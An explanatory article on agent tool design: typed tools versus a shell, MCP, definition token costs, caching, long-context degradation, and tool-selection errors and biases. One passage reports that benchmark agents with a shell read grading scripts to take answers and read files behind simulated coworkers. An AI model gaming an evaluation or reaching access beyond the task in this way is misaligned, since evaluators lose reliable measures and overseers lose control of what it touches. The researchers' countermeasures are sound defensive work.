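# Many specialised tools or a few general ones in language model agents

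## How does a language model agent see and use its tools?

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug in a program or close a support ticket, it needs other software that acts on what it writes. Developers supply that software as tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as a web search, a database query or a command line. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result each time, until it has finished the task.

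An agent's developer can give it many specialised tools, each with a single purpose, such as `create_incident` or `list_channels`. Alternatively, the developer can give it a few general tools, chiefly a shell (the text interface through which people type commands to an operating system), and let the model decide how to combine commands. The choice affects how much the agent costs to run, how often it picks a wrong action, and how easily its owner can limit what it does. Much of the disagreement over this choice is about how the model receives its tools.

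### The loop

The model never runs a tool. In the account that Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives to developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model writes a structured request, other software carries the request out, and the result comes back into the conversation. That other software is the scaffold, also known as the harness. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages what it gets to read. A task goes through these steps:

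1. The scaffold sends the model the user's task together with definitions of the available tools.
2. The model writes one or more tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The scaffold runs the calls and collects the results.
4. The scaffold sends a new request that contains everything so far: the definitions, the task, the model's calls and their results.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without calling a tool.

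The model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so everything it needs to know must be in the text of the current request, called its context. Developers measure that text in tokens, the units in which a model processes language, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Tool definitions, tool results and the conversation must all fit within it.

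A tool definition consists of a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. This one describes a tool for an imaginary helpdesk:

```json
{
  "name": "close_ticket",
  "description": "Close one support ticket.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The schema lets the scaffold reject a call that lacks a ticket number before the tool runs. Before a call, the only information about the tool in the model's context is its schema and description, not its code. If `close_ticket` actually deleted tickets, only a tool result could reveal it.

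Some tool definitions are already familiar to a model from its training. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, including a shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those schemas. According to the company, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Comparing a shell with a newly written set of tools therefore also means comparing a familiar interface with an unfamiliar one, which complicates nearly every experiment on the subject.

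### Where the tools come from

Until late 2024, a developer who wanted an agent to reach a chat service, a code repository and a database typically wrote a separate connector for each. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented an open standard, MCP, to replace those connectors. An MCP server wraps a service and offers its tools, and any agent application that follows the standard can connect to it. The application mainly uses two messages, `tools/list` to get the server's tool definitions and `tools/call` to run a tool by name.

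MCP also changed who decides what an agent can do. Easterbrook and Payne, in *Tool-space Interference*, a Microsoft Research talk on an analysis of 1,470 MCP servers, contrast it with Magentic-One, an agent system that Microsoft researchers built as a whole. When Magentic-One picked the wrong component for a job, its developers could adjust any part of the system. With MCP, users add servers while the agent is in use, and nobody has tested the combination. Two servers may each provide a tool named `search`. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, and applications should distinguish duplicates, for instance by adding a prefix. Prefixes don't solve the problem of near-duplicates such as `web_search` and `google_search`.

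The standard does not distinguish between specialised and general tools. The specification's examples include `get_weather`, which takes a location, and `execute_sql`, which takes a region and any database query the model writes. `get_weather` is a typed tool, with a fixed purpose and fixed arguments. `execute_sql` is a general tool, which accepts open-ended input and runs it as instructions. A shell is also a general tool, and its definition can be as short as a single text field for the command. Accepting free text is not enough to make a tool general. An email tool, for example, accepts any message body but can only send it.

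Early work used typed tools. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide when to call an application programming interface, or API (the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs), and with what arguments. The model could use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Five months later, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, reported training a model to use 16,464 APIs collected from an online marketplace. MCP followed in November 2024 and let any user extend a catalogue of tools. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, put downloads of its software kits at more than 90 million in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, though downloads are a loose measure of use. Coding agents, meanwhile, moved towards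 general tools. SWE-agent, a research system from 2024, gave its model specialised tools for working on code, but mini-SWE-agent, from 2025, offers only bash, the usual shell on Linux. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Is Bash All You Need?* and list Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Microsoft's Copilot Studio among the products that now build on a shell.

### One task, three tool sets

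Suppose a user of the imaginary helpdesk tells an agent to "close every support ticket older than 90 days and email its owner", and 40 open tickets qualify.

Suppose the agent has three narrow typed tools, `search_tickets`, `close_ticket` and `send_email`. The model calls `search_tickets` with a cutoff date, which adds 40 records to its context, each with a ticket number and the owner's address. It then needs 40 calls to close the tickets and 40 to email the owners, or 81 calls in all, including the search. A model can write several calls in one turn, so three turns might be enough, one to search, one to close the tickets and one to email the owners of the tickets that closed. The model still has to write out every call, and all 81 results come back into its context.

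With **one general API-request tool**, the agent sends every request through `api_request`, which takes a method, a path and a body and passes them to the helpdesk's API. The model sends `GET /tickets` with a date filter, then `PATCH /tickets/4812` with the new status, then a message to the owner, and so on down the list. This again takes 81 calls, one for each request, so a more general tool doesn't by itself save any work. The helpdesk's paths and field names must also come from the model's training or from the documentation, because no tool definition lists them. However, the model can use everything the API offers. If the helpdesk has a bulk-close operation that the typed catalogue leaves out, one call can replace 40.

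**With a shell.** The model writes a script:

```bash
cutoff=$(date -d "90 days ago" +%F)
curl -s -H "$AUTH" "$API/tickets?status=open&created_before=$cutoff" |
  jq -r '.[] | "\(.id) \(.owner_email)"' |
  while read -r id email; do
    curl -sf -o /dev/null -X PATCH -H "$AUTH" \
      --json '{"status":"closed"}' "$API/tickets/$id" &&
      echo "We have closed ticket $id." | mail -s "Ticket $id" "$email" &&
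      echo "closed $id"
  done
```

The script works out the date, fetches the tickets, and goes through them one at a time, closing each and writing to its owner if the closure succeeded. The model makes one call, and the 40 records pass between programs without entering the model's context. Only 40 short confirmations come back. This is composition, which means combining simple operations to do what no single tool does. Composition does not require a shell, since programmatic tool calling lets a model write the same kind of loop over typed tools.

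| Tool set | Definitions in context | Calls for 40 tickets | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three typed tools | 3 | 81 | Read tickets, close any ticket, email anyone |
| `api_request` | 1 | 81, or fewer with a bulk operation | Anything its credentials permit in the helpdesk's API |
| Shell | 1 | 1 | The same, plus whatever the machine's files, programs and network connections allow |

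The three versions also leave different decisions to the model. "Older than 90 days" could mean 90 days since someone opened the ticket or 90 days since the last reply. If `search_tickets` can filter only by creation date, its author has more or less settled the question; in the script, the model settles it. And if the model gets the cutoff wrong, the typed version at least puts the 40 records into the context before the first ticket closes. The script as written would close the wrong 40 tickets before the model read anything. (A cautious model could print the list first. Nothing obliges it to.)

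### Inventory, visible set and reachable effects

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, the set of moves open to an agent is called its action space. In a board game, a larger action space means that the player has more moves to choose between and can bring about more results, so one number measures both. People often apply the term to language model agents and count their tools. They are then using one count to represent at least three quantities that can change independently.

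An agent's inventory is all the tools it could be given or could find. Its visible set is the tools whose definitions are in the model's context at a given step. In 2023, Qin and colleagues had an inventory of 16,464 APIs, but their model could take in only 8,192 tokens, so in the version meant to resemble practical use a separate retrieval program picked out five APIs for each task. The inventory is often much larger than the visible set in current systems too. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) documents a scaffold that ships with fifteen tools, of which a model typically uses two, a shell and an editor. The Model Context Protocol project advises applications connected to hundreds or thousands of tools to fetch every definition but keep most of them out of the context until the model searches for them, because the definitions could otherwise fill most of the window.

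The number of tools an agent has depends on how they are defined. The marketplace groups Qin and colleagues' 16,464 APIs into 3,451 "tools", each of which may include several operations. Whoever writes the definitions can make a mail service one tool with five actions or five separate tools, and the agent can do the same things either way.

Reachable effects are everything the agent could change or read with its tools and credentials, alone or combined. Tool count is most misleading as a measure of these effects. At the time of Easterbrook and Payne's analysis, OpenAI's API accepted at most 128 tools in a request. Measured by tool count, an agent with 128 typed tools has an action space 128 times as large as an agent with only a shell, but the agent with the shell can usually change and read more.

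For a benchmark that simulates a software company, Mak and colleagues wrote a catalogue of 60 typed tools and compared it with a bare shell. The catalogue covers the operations that the tasks require and leaves out much of what a shell could reach. Nineteen of the tools act on GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, but none of them can delete a project. An agent with a shell and a sufficiently privileged GitLab account could do so with one line. During development, agents with a shell also read files that nobody had meant them to read. Some took answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were in a public repository, and some read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. For the runs they report, Mak and colleagues blocked network access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' files, which reduced the effects the agents could reach without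 changing the tools they could see.

Typed tools can also do more than their names suggest. `close_ticket` will close a ticket from this morning, because the 90-day rule is in the user's instruction and not in the tool. An agent that has both `search_tickets` and `send_email` can email customers' complaints to a stranger, although neither tool looks dangerous alone. To prevent both, a builder would need something narrower, such as a `close_stale_tickets` tool that checks the date and emails the owner itself.

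A shell can do only what its environment allows. In a sealed container with no network connection and no credentials, it cannot close a helpdesk ticket. The script above works only because any command can use `$AUTH`, the key to the helpdesk. With typed tools, the software that runs the tool can hold the key and use it only for the operations its author wrote.

Shortening the list of tools an agent sees therefore does not by itself limit what the agent can do. The MCP specification allows a server to list only the tools the caller has permission to use, but it separately requires servers to enforce access controls, which stop unauthorized calls. An agent with `api_request` and a privileged key can close tickets even if `close_ticket` is not on its list.

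## What do unused tool descriptions cost?

The scaffold sends every visible tool definition again with each request, whether or not the model ever uses the tool. If N is the number of visible tools, d the average length of a definition in tokens, and T the number of turns (requests to the model) in a task, then:

- definition tokens per turn = N × d
- definition tokens per task = N × d × T

With 200 tools at 235 tokens each, the definitions take up 47,000 tokens a turn, or 940,000 over 20 turns. If the task needs only three of the tools, about 926,000 of those tokens describe tools the agent never uses. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) does the same calculation for a company with 120 tools at 395 tokens each and gets 1.42 million tokens over 30 turns.

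T can be much larger than 20 or 30. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on a benchmark of real programming tasks. Sending it 200 unused definitions on every turn would add 7.2 million tokens, nearly doubling the total.

The bill grows much less than that, because providers charge less for text they have already processed.

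### Prompt caching

A language model computes intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and uses them when it processes later tokens. A token's states depend only on the text up to that token, so two requests that begin with the same text have the same states for that shared beginning. With prompt caching, the provider stores those states and computes only what comes after. OpenAI requires an exact match from the start of the prompt, so a change at any point prevents reuse of everything after it.

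Tool definitions suit caching because they sit at the front of the request and rarely change. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of reading from the cache as a tenth of the normal input price for most Claude models, a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. At a tenth, the first turn of the example is billed as 47,000 full-price tokens and each of the other 19 as 4,700, for a total of about 136,000 instead of 940,000. Anthropic also charges 25 percent extra for writing to the cache, which raises the total to about 148,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, the definitions would cost $7.52 without caching and about 65 cents with it.

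This assumes that each turn starts before the cache expires. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes from the last use, so if an agent waits ten minutes for someone's approval, the user pays for the cache write again. Coding agents mostly avoid this. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran one GitHub task through seven scaffolds. In the runs without an MCP server, between 77 and 98 percent of a typical run's input came from the cache.

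Removing tools partway through a task can cost more than it saves because of caching. Anthropic's requests put the tools first, then the developer's instructions, then the conversation, so changing one tool definition voids the cache for all three. Suppose the conversation has reached 60,000 tokens when the scaffold drops 100 of the 200 tools. With the old list, the next turn would have read 107,000 tokens from the cache, for the price of 10,700 uncached input tokens. With the new list, the provider must process and store the remaining 83,500 tokens again, for the price of about 104,000. The shorter list then saves the price of 2,350 tokens a turn, so the agent needs about 40 more turns to break even. The Model Context Protocol project gives developers the same warning.

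OpenAI and Anthropic both offer ways around this. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting restricts which tools the model may call without changing the list. This preserves the cache but frees no space, because the definitions stay in the context. Anthropic has a beta feature that adds a tool in a later message and leaves the original list unchanged. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* describes a similar arrangement for tools that the model finds by searching, whose definitions are added to the conversation instead of at the front of the prompt.

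Caching makes the definitions cheaper, but the model still attends to all 47,000 tokens, and they still count towards the context window. Longer prompts can also cost more per token. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, costs five times as much per token, cached tokens included, once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. In the example above, the conversation alone is well below that threshold, but the 200 definitions push the prompt over it.

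### How large real definitions are

For popular MCP servers, 235 tokens per tool is a low estimate. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives sizes for a setup with five servers, from which the last column follows:

| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
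| Sentry (error tracking) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (monitoring dashboards) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

Descriptions of 200 tools, at 950 tokens each, would take up 190,000 tokens a turn. Slack's 11 tools use almost as many tokens as GitHub's 35, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they use. Jira, which tracks software projects, would add another 17,000 tokens. Anthropic has seen tool definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

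The figures also depend on the version of the server. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), which compiles numbers from other publications, lists a GitHub server whose 80 tools take up 55,000 tokens. The official GitHub server that Alier Forment and colleagues attached in August 2026 had 44 tools. An agent's context can be long even before its user connects an MCP server. Claude Code's starts at about 22,000 tokens, which Alier Forment and colleagues attribute to its 27 built-in tools.

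Anthropic's example assumes a context window of 200,000 tokens. The definitions from the five servers fill more than a quarter of it, and 134,000 tokens would fill two thirds. In a window of a million tokens, which several current models offer, they would fill 5.5 and 13 percent. The Model Context Protocol project suggests that applications stop loading every definition at the start once the definitions pass a threshold, for example 1 to 5 percent of the window. The five servers exceed that range even in a million-token window.

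Tests by Alier Forment and colleagues give some evidence of how much definitions contribute to an agent's total token use. Four of the scaffolds they tested sent all 44 GitHub definitions with every request, and their successful runs used a median of 217,000 input tokens. A fifth, Hermes, sent seven definitions, two of which let the model look up and call the rest, and used 71,000. But this compares four runs of Hermes with twelve runs of the other four scaffolds, which differ from it in many ways, and they call the effect of how definitions are delivered a mechanism "worth testing".

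### Running out of room

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) treats context window size as a more serious limit than price, because an agent connected to many servers can fill its window before it finishes the task.

Tool results often take up more of the context than tool descriptions. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, studied an agent that fills in expense reports. Each tool result took 500 to 3,000 tokens, and a complex report accumulated 50,000 to 150,000 or more. Such a task fits in a 200,000-token window, but the longest reports would not fit if the definitions from Anthropic's five servers were loaded too. A catalogue of 2,000 tools at 235 tokens each would exceed the window before the task began.

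When the context gets close to its limit, many scaffolds compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. The tool definitions stay in full, so the agent loses detail from its own earlier work. In a 200,000-token window, 55,000 tokens of definitions take up more than a quarter of the space, so compaction happens that much sooner.

### Worse reasoning over longer input

Extra text may make an agent reason worse even when its context window has plenty of room left. Researchers test this by giving a model the same problem, with everything it needs to solve it, and changing only the amount of other text. In an early experiment of this kind, *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), accuracy fell as the input got longer, even when the added text only repeated the relevant paragraphs.

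*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long inputs reduce accuracy even when a model can find the relevant facts. The researchers put the facts of a problem first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Performance also dropped when the filler was only spaces, and even when the researchers masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. Larger commercial models gave mixed results with blank filler. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and nothing on simple sums, while Gemini gained 6 points on the same mathematics problems.

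Those models are now old. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, ran a similar test on reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, which write out their thinking before they answer. They placed a long passage of Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
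| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

On graduate-level science questions, the spread was wider. Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent.

In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, a model would remark that the passage was irrelevant and go on to the problem without visible confusion, but it then checked its work less. In one model, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12 percent and the reasoning after it by 36 percent. To test whether the filler itself was responsible, they cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 46 percent of the time with 16,000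 tokens of filler in front of the problem, compared with 21 percent with nothing in front, although the reasoning up to the cut was the same. Anthropic's figure for Slack's tools alone is more than 16,000 tokens.

Not every model is this sensitive. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) includes a control that padded prompts with irrelevant text to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Some models gave steady results whatever the padding, while others did much worse with certain kinds.

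Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents do worse as the number of steps grows, not as the context gets longer. Nine models carried out chains of dependent operations, such as keeping several account balances up to date. When Mittal shortened the history and passed along a running state instead, success fell faster as the chains grew. The log-odds of success dropped by 0.69 for each doubling in steps, against 0.44 with the full history. The models were small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and these chains stopped at 32 steps. More importantly, the shortened history left out the model's own earlier work, which it needed. The result is therefore compatible with models also doing worse when given text they don't need, such as the definition of an unused tool.

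None of these experiments used tool definitions as the filler, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. Tool definitions come before the task, as the Shakespeare did, but models may find them easier to ignore because they saw so many in training, or harder to ignore because a definition describes something the model could do next. It's reasonable to guess that a long tool list would lower a mid-sized model's score on hard problems by a few points, but this is only a guess.

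### Removing old results from an agent's context

The study by Lodha and colleagues is closer to real agent work, and its title seems to settle the matter. A GPT-5 agent had to enter 50 hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software, line by line, until the unallocated amount was exactly zero. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions. The researchers ran the whole set five times under each of three policies for what stayed in the context:

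| What the agent keeps | Bills completed (95% interval) | Tokens for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call and result | 71.0% (65.1–76.3) | 1,481,000 |
| The last five calls and results | 79.0% (73.5–83.6) | 535,000 |
| The last five, plus a short summary of the ones just before | 91.6% (87.5–94.4) | 553,000 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved in the same order, from 88.0 to 92.0 to 94.5 percent.

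The agent had the same 21 tools throughout, so the experiment varied how old results were handled, not the tool definitions. With the full history, 34 of the 73 failed attempts involved stale information. For example, the agent read an early snapshot of the form and entered a room charge that was already there. Keeping only five results cut those errors to 6, but the agent lost track of the remaining balance and stopped too early 18 times, up from 9. The summary reduced early stops to 3.

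Another comparison is also evidence that the content of the old results hurt performance more than their length did. When the agent kept ten calls and results instead of five, it used 53 percent more tokens and completed 80.0 percent of the bills, about the same as before. If length alone were the problem, keeping ten should have been worse than keeping five. A tool definition doesn't go stale as a form does, so a builder shouldn't expect a gain of 20 points from trimming the tool list.

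The saving in tokens probably overstates the saving in money as well. Deleting old results changes the text partway through the request, and OpenAI warns that cutting or summarizing the history can reset the cache from that point on. The agent with the full history sends more tokens, but most of them can be billed at the cached price.

### Are shorter descriptions better?

A builder could keep all the tools and shorten their descriptions to use fewer tokens, but many descriptions already say too little. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers. The descriptions of 56 percent did not make the tool's purpose clear, and 97.1 percent had at least one defect, such as leaving out the tool's limits or not explaining an argument.

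They then had a language model fill in whatever was missing and ran agents with the old and the new descriptions on a benchmark of MCP tasks. The fuller descriptions raised the success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also raised the number of steps by 67 percent and made performance worse in one case out of six. They increase both d and T in the formula at the start of this section, because the definitions are longer and the agent takes more turns. If the new descriptions made each definition twice as long, an agent taking 67 percent more turns would read more than three times as many definition tokens per task.

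Some additions to a tool description save more tokens than they use. Hasan and colleagues describe a stock-price tool whose description mentions a start and an end date but doesn't name the arguments for them. A model asked about last March uses the tool's `period` argument instead and pulls several years of prices into its context. Naming `start_date` and `end_date` and giving their format takes a few words and keeps the unneeded prices out.

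A better description also makes a model more likely to choose the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) added particular defects to tool descriptions and measured which tools the models selected. A clear account of what a tool does raised its chance of selection by 11.6 percent, and an accurate one by 8.8 percent. Being chosen more often helps the tool's developer, but it helps the user only if the tool is the right one, and the experiment did not measure whether tasks succeeded.

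Hasan and colleagues also removed parts of the full descriptions to see which ones mattered. No combination was best for every model and subject, but shorter versions often did as well as the full ones, and leaving out the examples never made a statistically significant difference. However, Anthropic reports that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy from 72 to 90 percent in an internal test. The test covered tools with complicated arguments, where a schema can't show which optional fields belong together or how to write a date. Examples are probably worth the extra tokens for tools like these, but not for one that takes a single ticket number.

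## Why would a longer list of tools cause wrong choices?

Every extra tool definition takes up context and gives the model one more tool it could call by mistake. The mistake is more likely when the extra tool resembles the right one. A helpdesk agent that needs `close_ticket` is unlikely to call `get_weather`, but it might well call `archive_ticket`.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose exactly one visible tool is right for the current step. The other m visible tools are distractors, meaning tools that the step doesn't need. Give the right tool a weight of 1 and each distractor a weight of w, and suppose the agent picks each tool with a probability proportional to its weight. Its chance of picking the right one is then

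p = 1 / (1 + mw)

If w is 0.01, the agent picks the right tool 100 times as often as any particular distractor. The weights below are made up, to illustrate how the formula behaves:

| Distractors | m | w | Right choice at one step | Right choice at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of the right tool | 5 | 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.61 |
| Unrelated tools | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.91 |

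The last column is p¹⁰, which assumes that the ten steps are independent. The five near-duplicates cause 39 tasks in 100 to fail and the 99 unrelated tools cause 9 to fail, so similarity can matter more than count. Since p depends only on the product mw, five near-duplicates do as much harm as 500 unrelated tools with these weights. If a list has both kinds, removing one near-duplicate helps slightly more than removing 90 unrelated tools.

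This formula is a special case of the conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how people choose between options. Each option gets a score s and a weight of eˢ, so w depends on how far a distractor's score falls below the right tool's. A gap of 4.6 gives a w of about 0.01, and a gap of 9.2 gives about 0.0001. Language models turn their scores for possible next tokens into probabilities in the same way, so the formula is a natural first guess. The match is not exact, because a tool's name often takes several tokens.

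m and w are hard to separate, because a bigger catalogue is likely to contain tools that are more alike. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently improve results and sometimes lowered accuracy. It suggests that near-identical tools, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different input assumptions, crowd out the right one. In a set of 500 tools, *JTPRO* (2026) counts 109 that fall into 37 groups with similar name prefixes, such as `get_page_`. A longer prompt may also raise w directly, if it makes the model check its work less, as the Shakespeare passages did.

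### What the formula leaves out

The ten-step figures treat every wrong call as fatal, but often the agent gets an error message and tries something else. If it recovers from a fraction r of its wrong choices, its chance of getting through a step rises to p + (1 − p)r. With the five near-duplicates, an r of 0.19 raises ten-step success from 0.61 to 0.67, and an r of 0.9 raises it to 0.95. The lower value is realistic for a small model. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use and found that the model recovered from 18.74 percent of its erroneous steps, counting errors of every kind. Stronger models probably recover more often, but some wrong calls, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

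Steps are not independent either. If a model confuses the same two tools every time they come up in a task, its errors are concentrated in a few tasks. In the extreme case, where a task's ten choices are either all right or all wrong, the agent with five near-duplicates would finish 95 percent of its tasks instead of 61 percent. Dependence can also do harm, because a model that has made one error may be more likely to make another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that something like it occurred in 20 to 48 percent of failures on three agent benchmarks, though judging which steps were wrong is partly subjective. Since the formula already counts a task as failed after one wrong choice, self-conditioning matters mainly because it makes recovery less likely.

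Several tools may also be acceptable at the same step. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 100 tools and counted every departure from one intended sequence of calls as a wrong choice. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite made 1.10 wrong calls per task and still completed all the tasks. A task failed if the model called a tool with no prepared output, so these "wrong" calls must have been workable alternatives or harmless extra calls.

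Even a single tool can cause a wrong choice, because the right choice may be to call nothing. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a related but unnecessary tool, and found that models answered some questions correctly only when the tool was absent. A one-sentence instruction about when to use the tool raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but the models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they needed it.

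### Tool-space interference

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, from September 2025, gives the full results of the server analysis that Easterbrook and Payne summarized in their talk. Tool-space interference occurs when tools that are reasonable on their own together make an agent less effective. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail outright.

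The researchers collected servers from two public registries, launched each one and catalogued its tools. Of the roughly 12,600 tools they found, 775 had the same name as another tool. The most common shared name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers, while `get_user` and `execute_query` each appeared on 11. Many more names overlapped without being identical. A list of examples for web search alone includes 23 names, such as `websearch`, `search_web` and `ai_web_search`. Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256 and the next ten each offered more than 100. At the time, OpenAI advised aiming for fewer than 20 tools at once, as a "soft suggestion".

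Identical names are mostly a problem for the scaffold, because model providers reject a request that contains two tools with the same name. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a scaffold failing to tell two such tools apart. The user had connected GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, whose servers each had a `get_file_contents` tool. Cursor sent a call meant for Obsidian to GitHub, a mistake that a better model would not have prevented. GitHub returned an error because the call did not include the repository's owner.

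Overlapping names do leave the choice to the model, and they are closer to the near-duplicates in the formula. But Microsoft Research counted how often the conditions for confusion arise and did not measure how often agents get confused. It tested servers one at a time, and a user who connects three of them will encounter few of these overlaps. A single very large server might be riskier than its size would lead one to expect, because tools that act on the same service tend to be similar.

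In the survey's main example of interference, a developer adds GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, which can then do a GitHub task in the browser, on the command line or through the new server. Any of the three might work, and the formula would score each choice as correct, but mixing them can fail. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser does not change the branch on the command line, and permission to use the server does not log the browser in.

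### Preferences between equivalent tools

When several tools would do equally well, a model's choice between them has to depend on something other than their function. In *BiasBusters*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied what determines this choice. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, for jobs such as weather forecasts and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group that all five could handle. Seven models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each API came first once.

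To measure bias, the researchers compared each API's share of the calls, Pᵢ, with an equal share of 1/K, where K is the number of APIs in the group:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

The score is the fraction of calls that would have to go to a different API to make the shares equal. With five APIs it runs from 0 to 0.8, and the models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. A score of 0.35 could mean that one API gets 55 percent of the calls and the other four get about 11 percent each. The same measure applied to positions in the list gave 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models with no clear favourite in a group tended to pick an API that came early in the list.

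Most of the models favoured the same APIs. The best predictor of an API's share of calls was how closely its description resembled the request, but a regression on this and six other features explained less than 40 percent of the variation. Training also has some effect. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection API, the API's share rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent.

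They also varied the number of equivalent tools from two to five, in one group and with one model. Bias rose or fell depending on which tools they removed, and they concluded that the composition of the list mattered more than its length. This fits what the formula implies about similarity, although the result concerns preferences rather than errors.

A preference between equivalent tools doesn't stop a task from succeeding, though it may send the user to a slower or more expensive service. It becomes an error when the tools are not quite equivalent. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested this in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They switched the models' reasoning off or set it to a minimum, and used a conditional logit model to separate the effect of a tool's definition from that of its position.

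In one test, the models chose between two order-placing tools that differed only in the name of the tool or its server. All five models picked the tool listed first in at least 92 percent of trials. Changes to the arguments had a larger effect than changes to names. When an email tool called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose it in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When the field was called `receiver`, they still chose the tool in 35 to 51 percent. The researchers suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a request for an account number rather than an email address. The effect disappeared when both fields had the same written description.

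They then added a `cc` field to one of the two email tools and asked the models to copy someone in. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. This is good evidence that a model can ignore a superficial preference when the task clearly requires one tool. But when that tool also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials, and in the rest they picked a tool that could not do what the user had asked. In terms of the formula, a single distractor had a weight between 0.5 and 0.9, far above the made-up 0.01. They chose the wording to mislead, but it came from real servers. Among 169 tools named `send_email` in a collection of MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 78 different sets of arguments.

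### How models represent the choice internally

Experiments on a model's internals could show whether it represents similar tools close together. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, recorded the hidden state just before a model wrote a tool's name. For each tool, they averaged this hidden state over two or three example requests and called the result a tool vector.

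Subtracting tool a's vector from tool b's gives a direction from a to b. Adding a multiple of that difference to the hidden state pushes the model towards b:

h ← h + α(b − a)

Here h is the hidden state and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried this on eight open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using a list of 15 tools. The push made the model call the target tool instead in 56 to 78 percent of 210 tool pairs, depending on the model. Without it, the models called that tool at most 1 percent of the time, and random pushes of the same size almost never worked. At least part of the choice is therefore present in the hidden state before the model writes anything.

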